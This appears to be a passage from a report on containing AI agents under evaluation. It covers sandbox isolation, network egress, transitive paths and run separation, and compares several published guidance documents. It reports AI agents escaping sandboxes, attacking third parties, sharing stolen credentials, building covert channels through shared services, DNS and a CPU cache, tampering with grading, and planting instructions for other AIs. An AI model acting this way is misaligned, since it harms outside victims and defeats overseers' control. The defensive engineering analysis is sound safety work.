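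A few of Anthropic's requirements can be checked with a yes or no: whether the environment connects to anything other than the model, whether the keys are inside the environment, and whether the prompt states the boundaries. This is possible because they prohibit something outright, whereas the vaguer requirements call for a quality that comes in degrees.

The government documents are vague for decent reasons. The US agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and any number they published in October could be wrong by spring. They are also writing for a wide range of organisations, whereas Anthropic can be stricter because it knows what its partners are testing and with which model. Still, two operators could adopt all ten US practices in good faith, and one could end up with much weaker containment than the other.

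Anthropic's list has a different limitation, which is that the company plainly based it on its own accidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The new practices add boundaries in the prompt, verification of the sandbox and live monitoring. They would very probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. They would also leave agents fewer services to attack, but it is harder to say how much else they would do against agents that find an unknown flaw in a correctly configured sandbox, as OpenAI's did.

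### When is it an incident?

An operator who has promised to respond to incidents needs to know when one has occurred. The US document is the most useful of the five for this because it defines two terms with some care.

An event counts as a control incident only if an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise measures that set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary ordered it. If an agent is ordered to break out of a sandbox and succeeds, as in the trial that Anthropic recommends, that is a test result, not a control incident. If the agent then continues into the next machine without orders, that may well be a control incident.

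The policies can be "explicit or implicit". AISI's case shows why implicit policies need to be included, since nobody had told those agents to leave real people alone. If only explicit policies counted, an operator who forgot to write a rule down could say that no agent had broken it.

Anthropic's case is less clear, but its runs are better read as control incidents, even though the open connection was the evaluator's fault. Claude was told to attack a named company and attacked a real company of that name, so one could argue that it followed its instructions. But the operator had directed it at an invented target in a simulation, and the agencies' examples of a control incident include an agent exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". On this reading, the runs would still meet the definition under Anthropic's original description of them as mainly an operational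 failure.

The agencies also distinguish a control incident, which an AI system causes, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. "Cybersecurity incident" is a much older term in US law and NIST guidance. The attack on Hugging Face was both, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents and Hugging Face had been broken into. But an agent that sends unauthorised messages to strangers, or spends money without permission, may cause a control incident without jeopardising anyone's computer. An organisation whose procedures start only when someone detects a breach could miss such a case.

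Near-misses, in which there was only a risk of a control incident, could prove more useful than incidents as a category because they come earlier and do less harm. If anyone at OpenAI had recorded the failed escape attempt of 8 May as a near-miss, the package service might have come under scrutiny about nine weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The agencies want operators to have mechanisms ready to block or stop an agent after a near-miss as well as after an incident.

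The definition's one weakness is the word "significant". The agencies leave severity scores for incidents to future work and, for now, tell each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and scoring. Two laboratories could therefore watch the same behaviour and only one of them log an incident. The people best placed to decide are also the people who would have to halt their own tests. The document partly addresses this by calling for a written control policy, which sets out responses to defined scenarios and enforces them automatically. Such a policy could have given OpenAI's responders in June the rule they lacked for stopping a run.

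### Does the US guidance neglect victims?

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar, 3 December), Parnes (2026) criticises the document for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

The agencies' guidance does cover affected parties. The last of its five stages, on reporting, begins with a practice called "Coordinate with Affected Parties", followed by notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In the preparation stage, the agencies also tell operators to create a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents and send information. By comparison, Anthropic's practices for its partners contain nothing on victims.

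The criticism is more persuasive if it concerns what a victim can rely on. A reporting channel helps people who know that an AI agent has attacked them and whose agent it was. The victims that Anthropic reached in July did not know of any attack. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but could not have known whose channel to use until OpenAI got in touch. These organisations needed the operator to realise what had happened and tell them quickly.

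Coordination with affected parties is therefore the practice that matters, but like the other nine, it is voluntary. The operator decides whether an event was significant, and outsiders cannot force it to treat one as significant. The agencies wrote for the people who run the agents, which is reasonable for a technical document but gives potential victims little direct help. Whether reporting should be compulsory is a question for legislators, and voluntary guidance could not have settled it.

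### Protecting the model from thieves

Standards against theft have had longer to mature, and they contain something that the containment guidance lacks, a scale. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences should be able to stop:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop a capable professional making a moderate or untargeted effort.
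- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state cyber organisations.
- Level 5 should stop most of the operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority.

RAND assigned resources to each type of attacker, from about $1,000 and a few days' work for an amateur to about $1 billion and years of work for a state. Nobody can test a $1 billion attack, so any claim to have reached the top level rests partly on judgement. But the levels still give a developer and an outsider the same standard to argue about.

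A comparable scale for evaluation sandboxes would have to describe a different attacker. RAND's weight thieves mostly start outside and have to get in. An agent under test starts inside with permission to run commands, costs little to run, and may be launched thousands of times. Budget and staff are therefore poor measures of the threat it poses, and Level 3 protection for the weights is, by itself, weak evidence that a sandbox on the same premises would contain the agent.

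Third-party testing makes security harder because a developer must give outsiders access to what it is protecting. Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, in May 2026 to make that access easier to arrange. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including staff of AI companies. Google supported the project.

The paper identifies seven categories of risk: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. A matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each risk under six types of access that an evaluator might have, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure. The paper also proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles behind the controls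 include giving people only the information they need and ending their access on time.

Each type of access can be shallow or deep. Hurel and colleagues use three levels of depth, taken from earlier work. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, and perhaps the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. White-box access gives the evaluator everything, including the weights. Each deeper level allows a more rigorous test but increases what a thief could gain from the evaluator, so a developer worried about theft will prefer to give shallower access.

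This conflicts with the containment guidance, though neither source discusses the conflict. Anthropic wants evaluators to monitor the model's thinking as well as its actions. The RUSI scheme classes the raw record of a model's reasoning as grey-box access because it is more sensitive than the final answer. An evaluator with black-box access could therefore see an agent's actions but not its reasoning, and would be less able to stop it in time. A developer that restricts access to protect its secrets may make its own agent harder to contain. The developer could run that part of the monitoring itself, but then the outside evaluator would have to trust the company whose model it is testing.

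The framework is also limited to closed models, whose weights are not public, and it leaves out access by government regulators and law enforcement. The paper acknowledges that its ratings are expert judgements. Careful specialists drew up its list of seven main security risks of outside testing in the spring of 2026, but the list does not include an agent leaving the test and attacking someone else, which caused that summer's incidents.

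Anthropic says the company-wide effort it began in early April to harden its defences also missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired some services that different teams had shared.

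Several of those measures would work equally well in a test environment. Blocking outbound traffic prevents thieves from copying weights out and agents from reaching third-party servers. Retiring shared services removes a target for intruders and a way for agents to communicate with each other. An evaluator who already meets a demanding standard for protecting weights has done part of the work of containing agents, provided the test machines are inside the protected area and nobody has exempted them to make testing easier.

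Information can also leak to the agent. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and taken some precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. These details are less valuable than model weights, but an agent planning to deceive its evaluators would find them useful. The US agencies' advice to limit agents' access to sensitive information should probably extend to information about the test itself.

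### Hazardous questions and answers

These documents give the least attention to test material on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's practices and the Australian guidance are both about cyber capability, so neither covers a set of questions on growing a dangerous virus. The US definition of a control incident applies in any field, but only when an agent does something uninstructed. A contractor copying the questions and model answers to a personal laptop would therefore be an ordinary security breach, however dangerous the contents.

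The most direct advice comes from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, in an essay that AISI summarised alongside the network's best-practice document. The institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about what an evaluation is for and how it works, but use "selective disclosure" for the dangerous parts. It says they should withhold sensitive details such as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets, and what they have learned about defeating a model's safeguards.

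The institute gives two reasons for keeping the questions secret. The first is misuse, since a good set of questions with correct answers is a partial guide to causing harm. The second is contamination, because public questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well by remembering the answers. Evaluators therefore also have a selfish motive for secrecy, since it keeps their tests useful. But outsiders cannot check whether secret questions were any good, so a claim that a model failed a secret biology test rests largely on the reputation of whoever set it.

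Selective disclosure covers what an evaluator leaves out of a published report, but not who inside the organisation may read the material, where copies may be stored or when staff should delete them. The RUSI framework comes closer because it treats evaluation data as a separate type of access with its own levels. An outsider sees minimal documentation at the lowest level, the results at the next, and the full threat models, which describe how someone might do harm, only at the highest. An evaluator could apply the same grading to its own staff and contractors, and to transcripts as well as questions. A transcript in which a model without safeguards has answered a dangerous question correctly may be more hazardous than the question set, and a busy laboratory produces new ones every day.

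Governments classified information about nuclear weapons long before AI. US law restricts information about their design from the moment it comes into existence, whoever produces it, so an evaluator needs government involvement to write a realistic test. Biology has no equivalent restriction, and much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers. The danger often comes from selecting, correcting and ordering that knowledge, which a capable model does when it answers test questions.

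## How strongly must an agent's code be separated from the machine it runs on?

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program makes a system call, which is a request to a kernel. The strength of a sandbox depends mostly on which kernel handles the agent's requests and how much of the host the agent could reach through it. Evaluators can choose from roughly six arrangements.

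| Arrangement | What it shares with the host | What must fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The kernel, and the files and rights of a user account | Nothing, for anything the account may touch | None |
| Container | The kernel | The host's kernel, or the container's settings | Very little |
| Container with an intercepting kernel | The host's kernel, but only through the intercepting one | The intercepting kernel, then the restrictions around it | Slower file access; some programs break |
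| Micro virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor and a few simulated devices | Usually the sandbox's own kernel, then the hypervisor or a simulated device | Fixed memory; often no graphics processors |
| Full virtual machine | The same, with many more simulated devices | The same, with more code that could contain a flaw | Slower starts and more memory |
| Dedicated machine | Only the network and the systems that manage the machine | Controls outside the machine | One computer for each run, and the work of wiping it |

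### From a shared kernel to a separate machine

Inspect lets an evaluator run an agent's commands as an ordinary process, an option its documentation labels "no sandbox". Hawk blocks this option at every isolation level because, as METR explains, the commands would have access to the evaluator's own credentials and files. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a design that confines a process using Linux's own tools and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, on the grounds that containers and virtual machines are excessive for a Python call lasting 50 milliseconds. This design may suit a coding assistant, but it is a poor choice for a hacking test because the agent still deals directly with the host's kernel.

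Containers are the most common sandbox for agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). They share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that affects one container affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes. Running the agent under a restricted user account inside the container adds little protection. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a capable model may still gain administrator rights there.

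gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles many requests itself. For example, when a program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and makes no call to the host. Other requests do lead to calls to the host's kernel, so gVisor itself runs under tight restrictions. An attack written for the host's kernel would reach gVisor's substitute instead.

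gVisor slows most agents only slightly. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts the overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% for sequential file reads. The model in that system took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so users would hardly notice the delay. Software that depends on unusual system calls can run badly or not at all. gVisor also has the practical advantage of not needing nested virtualisation, according to the documentation of Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Many rented cloud machines are already virtual machines, and some do not allow another to run inside them.

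A micro virtual machine has its own real kernel and very few simulated devices, so an agent that takes over the kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Firecracker, the software that *Tracekit Box* uses, starts one in the low hundreds of milliseconds. According to Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation*, Kata Containers lets an operator run existing containers in micro virtual machines by changing one setting.

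Stronger isolation reduces a sandbox's fidelity to an ordinary machine more than its speed. METR's micro virtual machines generally cannot run 32-bit programs, and one type also breaks the Chromium browser's own sandbox. When METR ran a loop of short programs on its Kata machines, about 35 started each second, compared with 410 in a less restrictive mode. The slowdown comes from logging, because each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five such sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what a user can do in them. Two passed 19 tests each, and the other three passed 12 each.

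A full virtual machine imitates a computer more completely than a micro virtual machine, which helps when a cyber range needs, for example, a Windows server. But each additional device it imitates is more code in which an agent might find a flaw, so it isn't necessarily safer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times when asked to, once after the tester had installed the latest software. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, introduces the result with "It won't work". That is fair for the off-the-shelf machine in the trial, which had many features to attack. A stripped-down machine has fewer, but the trial provides no evidence that one would have contained the model.

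An agent that took over a dedicated machine would still have to get past the controls outside it. But dedicated machines are hard to scale, because an evaluator with thousands of runs needs either many computers or a reliable way to wipe each one between runs, including its firmware, which reinstalling the operating system does not erase.

Two sandboxes of the same kind can also differ a good deal. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured five products on one host. During a heavier workload, the three micro virtual machines made 8, 13 and 25 distinct types of system call to the host, compared with 41 for gVisor and 62 for an ordinary container. That is the order one would expect. But the authors also counted how many of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks were reachable, and the order changed: 5 for gVisor, 7, 11 and 12 for the micro virtual machines,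 and 11 for the container. (A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and they refuse to combine their measures into one ranking.)

They found that, in practice, the products differed mostly in how quickly they adopted fixes to their underlying software. Some did so at once, while another was more than 471 days behind. An evaluator who chooses a strong type of sandbox but leaves it unpatched for a year loses much of the benefit.

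### How evaluation platforms arrange the pieces

UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit for Inspect in August 2025, with three plugins. Docker Compose runs a group of containers on one machine and is an easy place to start. The Kubernetes plugin handles larger environments and adds or removes containers as demand changes. It grew out of the institute's own infrastructure, and UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* cautions that other organisations may have to adapt it. Proxmox, which manages virtual machines, is for high-risk tests. Inspect now supports eight sandboxing options, including commercial cloud sandboxes.

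The toolkit comes with a protocol for choosing among these options. The UK AI Security Institute classifies isolation on three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. Host covers how well the sandbox keeps the agent from escaping or compromising the host machine. Network covers contact with outside systems, including the internet. The senior person responsible for a test and its technical lead are supposed to decide case by case.

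Each axis has numbered levels, and a short code combines them. For example, in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's threat model, which they label T0.H2.N2, a single operator runs code it does not fully trust, such as Python written by an agent, on infrastructure it does trust. Grading each axis separately makes it harder to overlook weakness on one because of strength on another. AISI's own July tests were strong on the host axis, since the virtual machines' isolation held, but about as weak as possible on the network axis.

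UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* mentions that METR built Hawk on top of Inspect. Hawk reduces the choice of isolation to two levels. At the standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and each task's author decides its network access. At the strict level, containers run without special privileges, the person launching the evaluation controls the network, and the sandbox runs on either gVisor or a micro virtual machine. If Hawk can't apply one of the strict controls, it stops with an error instead of starting a weaker sandbox. A silent fallback would repeat the problem at Irregular, where everyone believed a control was in place when it wasn't.

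Tasks that need a graphics processor, the chip that does most AI computation, are an exception at strict because none of Hawk's stronger sandboxes can use one. Such a task can run at strict only if the evaluator explicitly accepts an ordinary container for the part that needs the processor. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of actions or dedicated infrastructure.

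Other designs put one barrier inside another. In CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, each harness has its own disposable virtual machine, and the agent's work runs in containers inside it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) uses the same nesting for a benchmark in which agents try to break out of a container. The flag the agent must find is in the surrounding virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container can reach the flag but is still isolated from the host.

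The main difference is where the harness runs. Inspect and Hawk keep it outside the sandbox. CrowdStrike puts it in the same virtual machine as the agent's containers. That virtual machine protects the company's other systems if an agent takes over the harness, but an agent that escapes its container could reach the harness without escaping the virtual machine. The Inspect layout seems better for dangerous-capability tests, where protecting the score and the record matters as much as protecting the host.

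### What belongs outside the sandbox

The grader should run outside the sandbox because an agent that controls it can give itself a passing grade, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents were trying to do in July. Inspect runs the scorer's code with the evaluation program, but a scorer may still have to run the agent's work in the sandbox or read files from it. The agent controlled the machine those files come from, so the scorer should treat them as the agent's claims about what happened.

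The harness can also write the log from outside the sandbox, since every command and result passes through it. The agent can't edit this log, and it survives when the evaluator destroys the sandbox. But the log is incomplete, because a single command may start a program that does many things that the harness doesn't record. METR's Kata sandboxes partly address this by recording every program start, and the virtual machine is designed to halt if it loses one of those records.

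An agent with the model developer's API key could run more copies of itself unmonitored, so METR keeps the key out of both the sandbox and the harness. The harness has only a short-lived token for a gateway, which calls the model on its behalf.

Keeping real keys out of the sandbox is harder when the agent program has to run there and call the model. In its OpenClaw trial, AISI gave the agent dummy keys and sent its requests through a proxy, an intermediary server. *Tracekit Box* similarly keeps a placeholder in the virtual machine, and a proxy on the host substitutes the real key only for approved destinations.

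A harness kept outside the sandbox can still be attacked, because it has to read whatever the sandbox sends back. The UK AI Security Institute names attacks on Inspect's own code as a future risk. METR assumes that a malicious task could bypass any check made by the harness, so its cluster also checks the final specification of every sandbox.

### Why machines should be single-use

Evaluators repeat cyber tests thousands of times, which makes rare failures likely. If a boundary had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each run, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one failure over the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched in July would be 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^141,006, or about 76%.

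Evaluation runs that share a machine are not independent. An agent that escapes its sandbox once can leave behind a file, an account or a changed setting that every later agent can use. This also makes the results less reliable, since a later agent may succeed by using an earlier one's work. Using a new machine for each run at least limits the effects of a lucky escape to that run.

Inspect creates a new sandbox for each attempt at a task and removes it when the task ends. It also blocks containers from writing to the host's directories by default, because an agent could otherwise change the settings that later runs depend on. Fast start times make it practical to use a new sandbox for each attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a start time of under 200 milliseconds for E2B, a commercial service built on Firecracker.

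OpenAI ran its agents in separate containers, but notes still passed between runs because the agents all used the same permanent package service. Disposable sandboxes are of limited use if they share a lasting service that agents can write to. The service has to be read-only or as short-lived as the sandboxes.

Information can also persist through training, because deleting a machine doesn't remove what a model has learned on it. The agents that devised a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board was active. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels, which probably made the idea more obvious during the evaluation.

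Deleting or resetting a sandbox can also destroy evidence. CrowdStrike's design lets staff snapshot and inspect a virtual machine before resetting it, and OpenAI preserved the package service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July. A sensible rule would be to delete ordinary sandboxes automatically and keep a copy of any that a monitor has flagged.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after July 2026

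OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It designed the new system on the assumption that an agent may compromise any single workload, service or machine, including through a previously unknown flaw. It therefore limits the sandboxes' network access with two independent sets of controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still reach. The July escape went through the package service, so a stronger sandbox without these other changes would have left that route open.

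Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to what it calls "more robust isolation" and has set its own unreleased models to look for weaknesses in its virtualisation software. "More robust" could describe several rows of the table, so outsiders can't compare the new arrangement with OpenAI's. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations for escapes from its sandbox tooling and found none, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

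### Should every agent test use a virtual machine?

Both companies reserve their stronger isolation for some workloads, which means that someone has to decide which tests are high-risk. The topic of the test is a poor guide. OpenAI's first known escape attempt, on 8 May, came from an agent that was trying to complete a spreadsheet. A virtual machine would not have blocked that attempt, which was aimed at the package service, but the case shows that an agent may attack its surroundings during thoroughly dull work. What it can achieve depends more on the model's ability than on the assignment. (OpenAI's rule also covers "untrusted" code, and one could argue that all code from a model under test is untrusted.)

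Compatibility is now a stronger objection to strict isolation than speed. Startup takes a fifth of a second, which is trivial in a run where the model may need longer than that for each reply. METR says most tasks run unchanged at its strict level, but some tests need graphics processors or 32-bit software, and some evaluators rent machines on which they can't start a virtual machine. A universal rule would push evaluators to drop those tests or to seek exemptions until the exemptions became routine.

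Virtual machines can also give evaluators false comfort. They did not keep AISI's agents away from real people, and they would not have closed the connection that Anthropic's agents used. If an evaluator has time for only one improvement, checking the network will often help more than adding virtual machines.

A virtual machine still makes sense as the minimum wherever a model with strong cyber abilities can run its own code, whatever the task, and wherever the evaluator has removed the safeguards. In light of the Trail of Bits trial, the most capable cyber models also need a second barrier around the virtual machine. Tests that need a graphics processor could use a dedicated machine instead. For weaker models, gVisor is a reasonable substitute, and a written exam in which the model has no tools needs no sandbox. Much of this can be done by changing defaults. Hawk already offers the stronger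 sandboxes, but it runs evaluations at the standard level, usually in an ordinary container, unless its operator or the evaluator chooses otherwise.

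## What should an evaluated agent be able to reach over a network?

A virtual machine separates an agent from the computer it runs on but doesn't restrict traffic that the evaluator lets through, so the evaluator has to decide separately what the agent may contact. The roughly five options are listed here from strictest to loosest. The API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model.

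| Option | What the agent can do | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Run commands in its own sandbox and attack dummy machines on the same closed network | The isolation, and anything staff carry in or out |
| The model's API only | Also send text to a model and get replies | The server that relays the calls, and every feature of the API that it passes on |
| An offline copy | Also install packages and read web pages that staff saved in advance | The server holding the copy, and its lack of other connections |
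| A monitored gateway with an allowlist | Also contact approved outside addresses | The filter, the list and every site on the list |
| Open internet | Contact anyone | The agent |

### From no network to the open internet

The strictest version of the first option is an air gap, in which no cable or wireless link connects the test machines to any other network. Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought that models with the strongest cyber abilities may now need one, because OpenAI's agents had got past ordinary network restrictions. An air gap is also fairly easy to inspect. However, an agent can't run without its model, so the weights have to be inside the gap too. This makes an air gap possible for a developer but not for an outside evaluator who calls the developer's servers.

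Running the harness outside the sandbox, as Inspect and Hawk do, gives much of the benefit of an air gap and is easier to set up. The harness can call the model, so the sandbox needs no outside connection. The protection is weaker than an air gap because the harness is on a network and reads whatever the sandbox sends back.

If the agent program has to run inside the sandbox, it needs a connection to the model's API, and that connection can reveal a good deal. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the OpenClaw trial began with all external access blocked except for internal servers that relayed calls to models. A single call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent worked out a timeline of the institute's research. The relay should therefore accept one kind of request, to one model, and refuse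 everything else, including web search and other tools that the developer runs on its own servers.

Many tasks also need software packages or reference material. Staff can download these beforehand and serve the offline copy from inside the test network. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese account of a similar system, explains that OpenAI saved and indexed real web pages so that models could practise searching without accessing the live web. A copy goes out of date, and eventually an agent will want a package that nobody saved. The task will then fail, but that is much better than a containment failure.

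Unlike an offline copy, a cache can usually fetch content it doesn't already hold. OpenAI's old research environment had a web cache that gave some workloads access to internet content under central controls. On 26 May, agents using it found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had left exposed. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a small application there that relayed web traffic. (OpenAI has no evidence that this had anything to do with the July breach.) The cache must have been passing on live requests, including some that changed things on another company's site, which made it a gateway in practice.

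A gateway checks each outgoing request against an allowlist and records it. This works best if the list is short and the sites on it do very little. METR's two Python package hosts are reasonable candidates. A site where users can publish their own programs is a poor candidate, because someone, possibly the agent, can put a relay there.

The filter may also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found one in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. The flaw could have let an agent send data outside the approved networks.

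Even a perfect filter controls only which sites an agent can reach, not what it does there. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A gateway can reduce this risk by letting agents read pages but not submit anything, though even a request to read a page sends some data out.

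An evaluator who gives an agent open internet access relies on the agent's judgement and on the defences of other people's systems. The agent may not have to attack a system itself. CyberScoop reports that during AISI's July tests, an agent left malicious instructions where it thought other people's AI systems might find and follow them.

### Why "no direct internet access" is not "no internet access"

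Blocking direct internet access restricts only an agent's first network connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access, and OpenAI concluded that this restriction is insufficient when agents can reach shared services, cloud systems or private network links that connect to other systems.

For example, suppose no rule allows a sandbox to contact the internet, but it can contact three services. A package mirror keeps copies of public software packages and downloads new ones. A web cache stores pages and fetches any that it lacks. A logging service collects records from the other machines and sends them to an outside company, which displays them on a dashboard. In the diagram, an arrow means "can open a connection to".

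```
sandbox          →  package mirror, web cache, logging service
package mirror   →  internet, logging service
web cache        →  internet, logging service
logging service  →  internet
```

The sandbox can directly reach the three services and nothing else. An auditor who read only the first line could truthfully report that it has no direct internet access. The other lines add more:

- Through the package mirror, the sandbox can reach the internet and the logging service.
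- Through the web cache, it can reach the same two.
- Through the logging service, it can reach the internet.

That makes five routes out. Three go through a single service, and the other two go through either the mirror or the cache and then through the logging service.

Not every route is usable in practice. A mirror working as intended fetches only packages from a known registry, but a flaw or a careless setting might let an agent make it fetch something else. The safe assumption is that an agent may take control of any service it can contact, and the evaluator can then remove the routes one by one.

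| Change | Routes still open |
|---|---|
| None | Five |
| Fill the mirror in advance and cut its internet link | Four |
| Do the same for the cache | Three, all ending at the logging service's internet link |
| Stop the sandbox from contacting the logging service | Two: mirror to logging service to internet, and cache to logging service to internet |
| Cut the logging service's internet link | None |

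In the fourth row, the sandbox can contact only two services, and neither has an internet connection. A careful engineer might stop there, but both services can still send records to a third service that does have one. Cutting that third service's link to the outside dashboard closes both remaining routes, and staff can use a dashboard inside the network instead. If they insist on the outside dashboard, they can restrict the link to a single address and a single type of message. This leaves a narrow route open, which the evaluator should record.

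A computer can do this check easily. It starts with the sandbox, adds everything the sandbox can contact, then adds everything those services can contact, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the internet is on the final list, the sandbox has a transitive path to it. Checking each service separately will miss the longer paths.

The hard part is making sure the diagram is complete. One service that is easy to forget is DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses and runs in the background on most networks. In September, OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to identify a person from biographical clues. The search tool they supplied found nothing. According to Huxiu, the model then discovered that DNS could still contact the outside world and used it to query an external chatbot. It asked for the capital of France, got the answer "Paris", and then sent the clues,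 but it never identified the person.

Nobody had asked the model to test the network. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* that OpenAI responded to the bypass by pausing tool-using work with its most capable models, about a month after publishing its plans for a stricter network. In the invented example, the DNS lookup service would be a fourth entry on the first line, with its own arrow to the internet. Sandboxes that only need to look up machines inside the test can use a lookup service that contains only those names and can't forward queries to other servers.

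### Separating zones and runs

Closing every route to the internet still leaves the evaluator's own systems exposed to the agent. Network segmentation limits the damage an agent can do by putting evaluation, research and production in separate zones. The evaluation zone holds the sandboxes and the services they need. Staff train and study models in the research zone, and the production zone serves customers.

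When two zones have to exchange data, the more trusted one should open the connection. For example, a research machine might collect results from the evaluation zone while the firewall blocks any connection in the other direction. That machine still reads files an agent may have written, so it should have few privileges.

OpenAI's package service was in its research environment and served both training and evaluation, so an agent that took it over was already outside the evaluation. The boundary between research and production seems to have been more effective, since OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked.

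Each run should also have its own credential, which expires when the run ends. OpenAI's agents built their message board without exploiting a flaw, because the login they shared already let them write files to the package service. The flaw they exploited in June turned that login into administrator access. Separate, short-lived credentials give an agent less access to pass on. They also let responders see which run did what and cut one off without stopping the others.

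Separate credentials don't stop runs from communicating if the runs can change a service they share. Within days of OpenAI removing the shared login, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names. A service with no upload function is still writable if a request to it leaves a trace that another run can see.

The remedy is either a disposable service for each run or a single read-only service for all runs. A read-only service suits packages well because they rarely need to change during a test.

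Communication between runs matters partly because it lets agents combine what they find. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and posted the credentials on the message board for agents in other runs.

Agents that share what they find through a common service can be far more likely to escape than agents working alone. Suppose that breaking out takes three steps in order, and that an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of managing each one. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of managing all three, so the chance of an escape over 1,000 separate runs is about 0.1%. If each run instead starts where the earlier ones stopped and tries only the next step, any three successes among the 1,000 runs are enough, and the chance of an escape is more than 99%. Real steps aren't this tidy, but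 an estimate based on isolated runs can be badly wrong when the runs share a service.

Some tests need agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that their habit of improvising channels came from this training. An evaluator testing a team of agents can give them a channel within a single run and record everything they send. Other runs should have no access to that channel.

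Perfect separation between runs is hard to achieve on shared hardware. In one OpenAI experiment that Huxiu describes, two agents ran in separate virtual machines with no network and no file that both could write to. They still exchanged messages through their shared processor's cache. The researchers had given hints about the direction or coding of the messages in most of these trials, so the result is weak evidence that agents would do this unprompted. It is still a good reason not to promise that runs on the same machine cannot communicate. Each run needs its own machine if even a small leak of information would matter.

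All of these boundaries depend on rules that the agent must not be able to edit. A firewall inside the sandbox is of little use once an agent has administrator rights there, so the rules have to run on equipment outside it. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls, which ran outside the agent's virtual machine, blocked a direct connection from an agent that already controlled that machine. In a rented cloud, though, any sufficiently privileged account can change the network rules, so the credentials for those accounts have to stay out of the evaluation zone and out of every service that the agents can reach.

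### What the redesigned networks allow

OpenAI made the largest changes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that right after the July incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. The new network is meant to prevent a single compromised workload or supporting service from giving access, by itself, to the internet or other internal networks.

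This standard is useful because an evaluator can apply it to a diagram. In the invented example, the original network fails the standard no matter which of the three services the agent takes over. After the last change, an agent that controls the mirror can reach the logging service, but neither service has a route out.

OpenAI enforces the standard with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. High-risk or untrusted workloads can have no direct or transitive internet access, though for specific tasks they may use a service that provides cached internet content. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages, but only case by case. Additional controls are meant to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary or creating a new outbound path.

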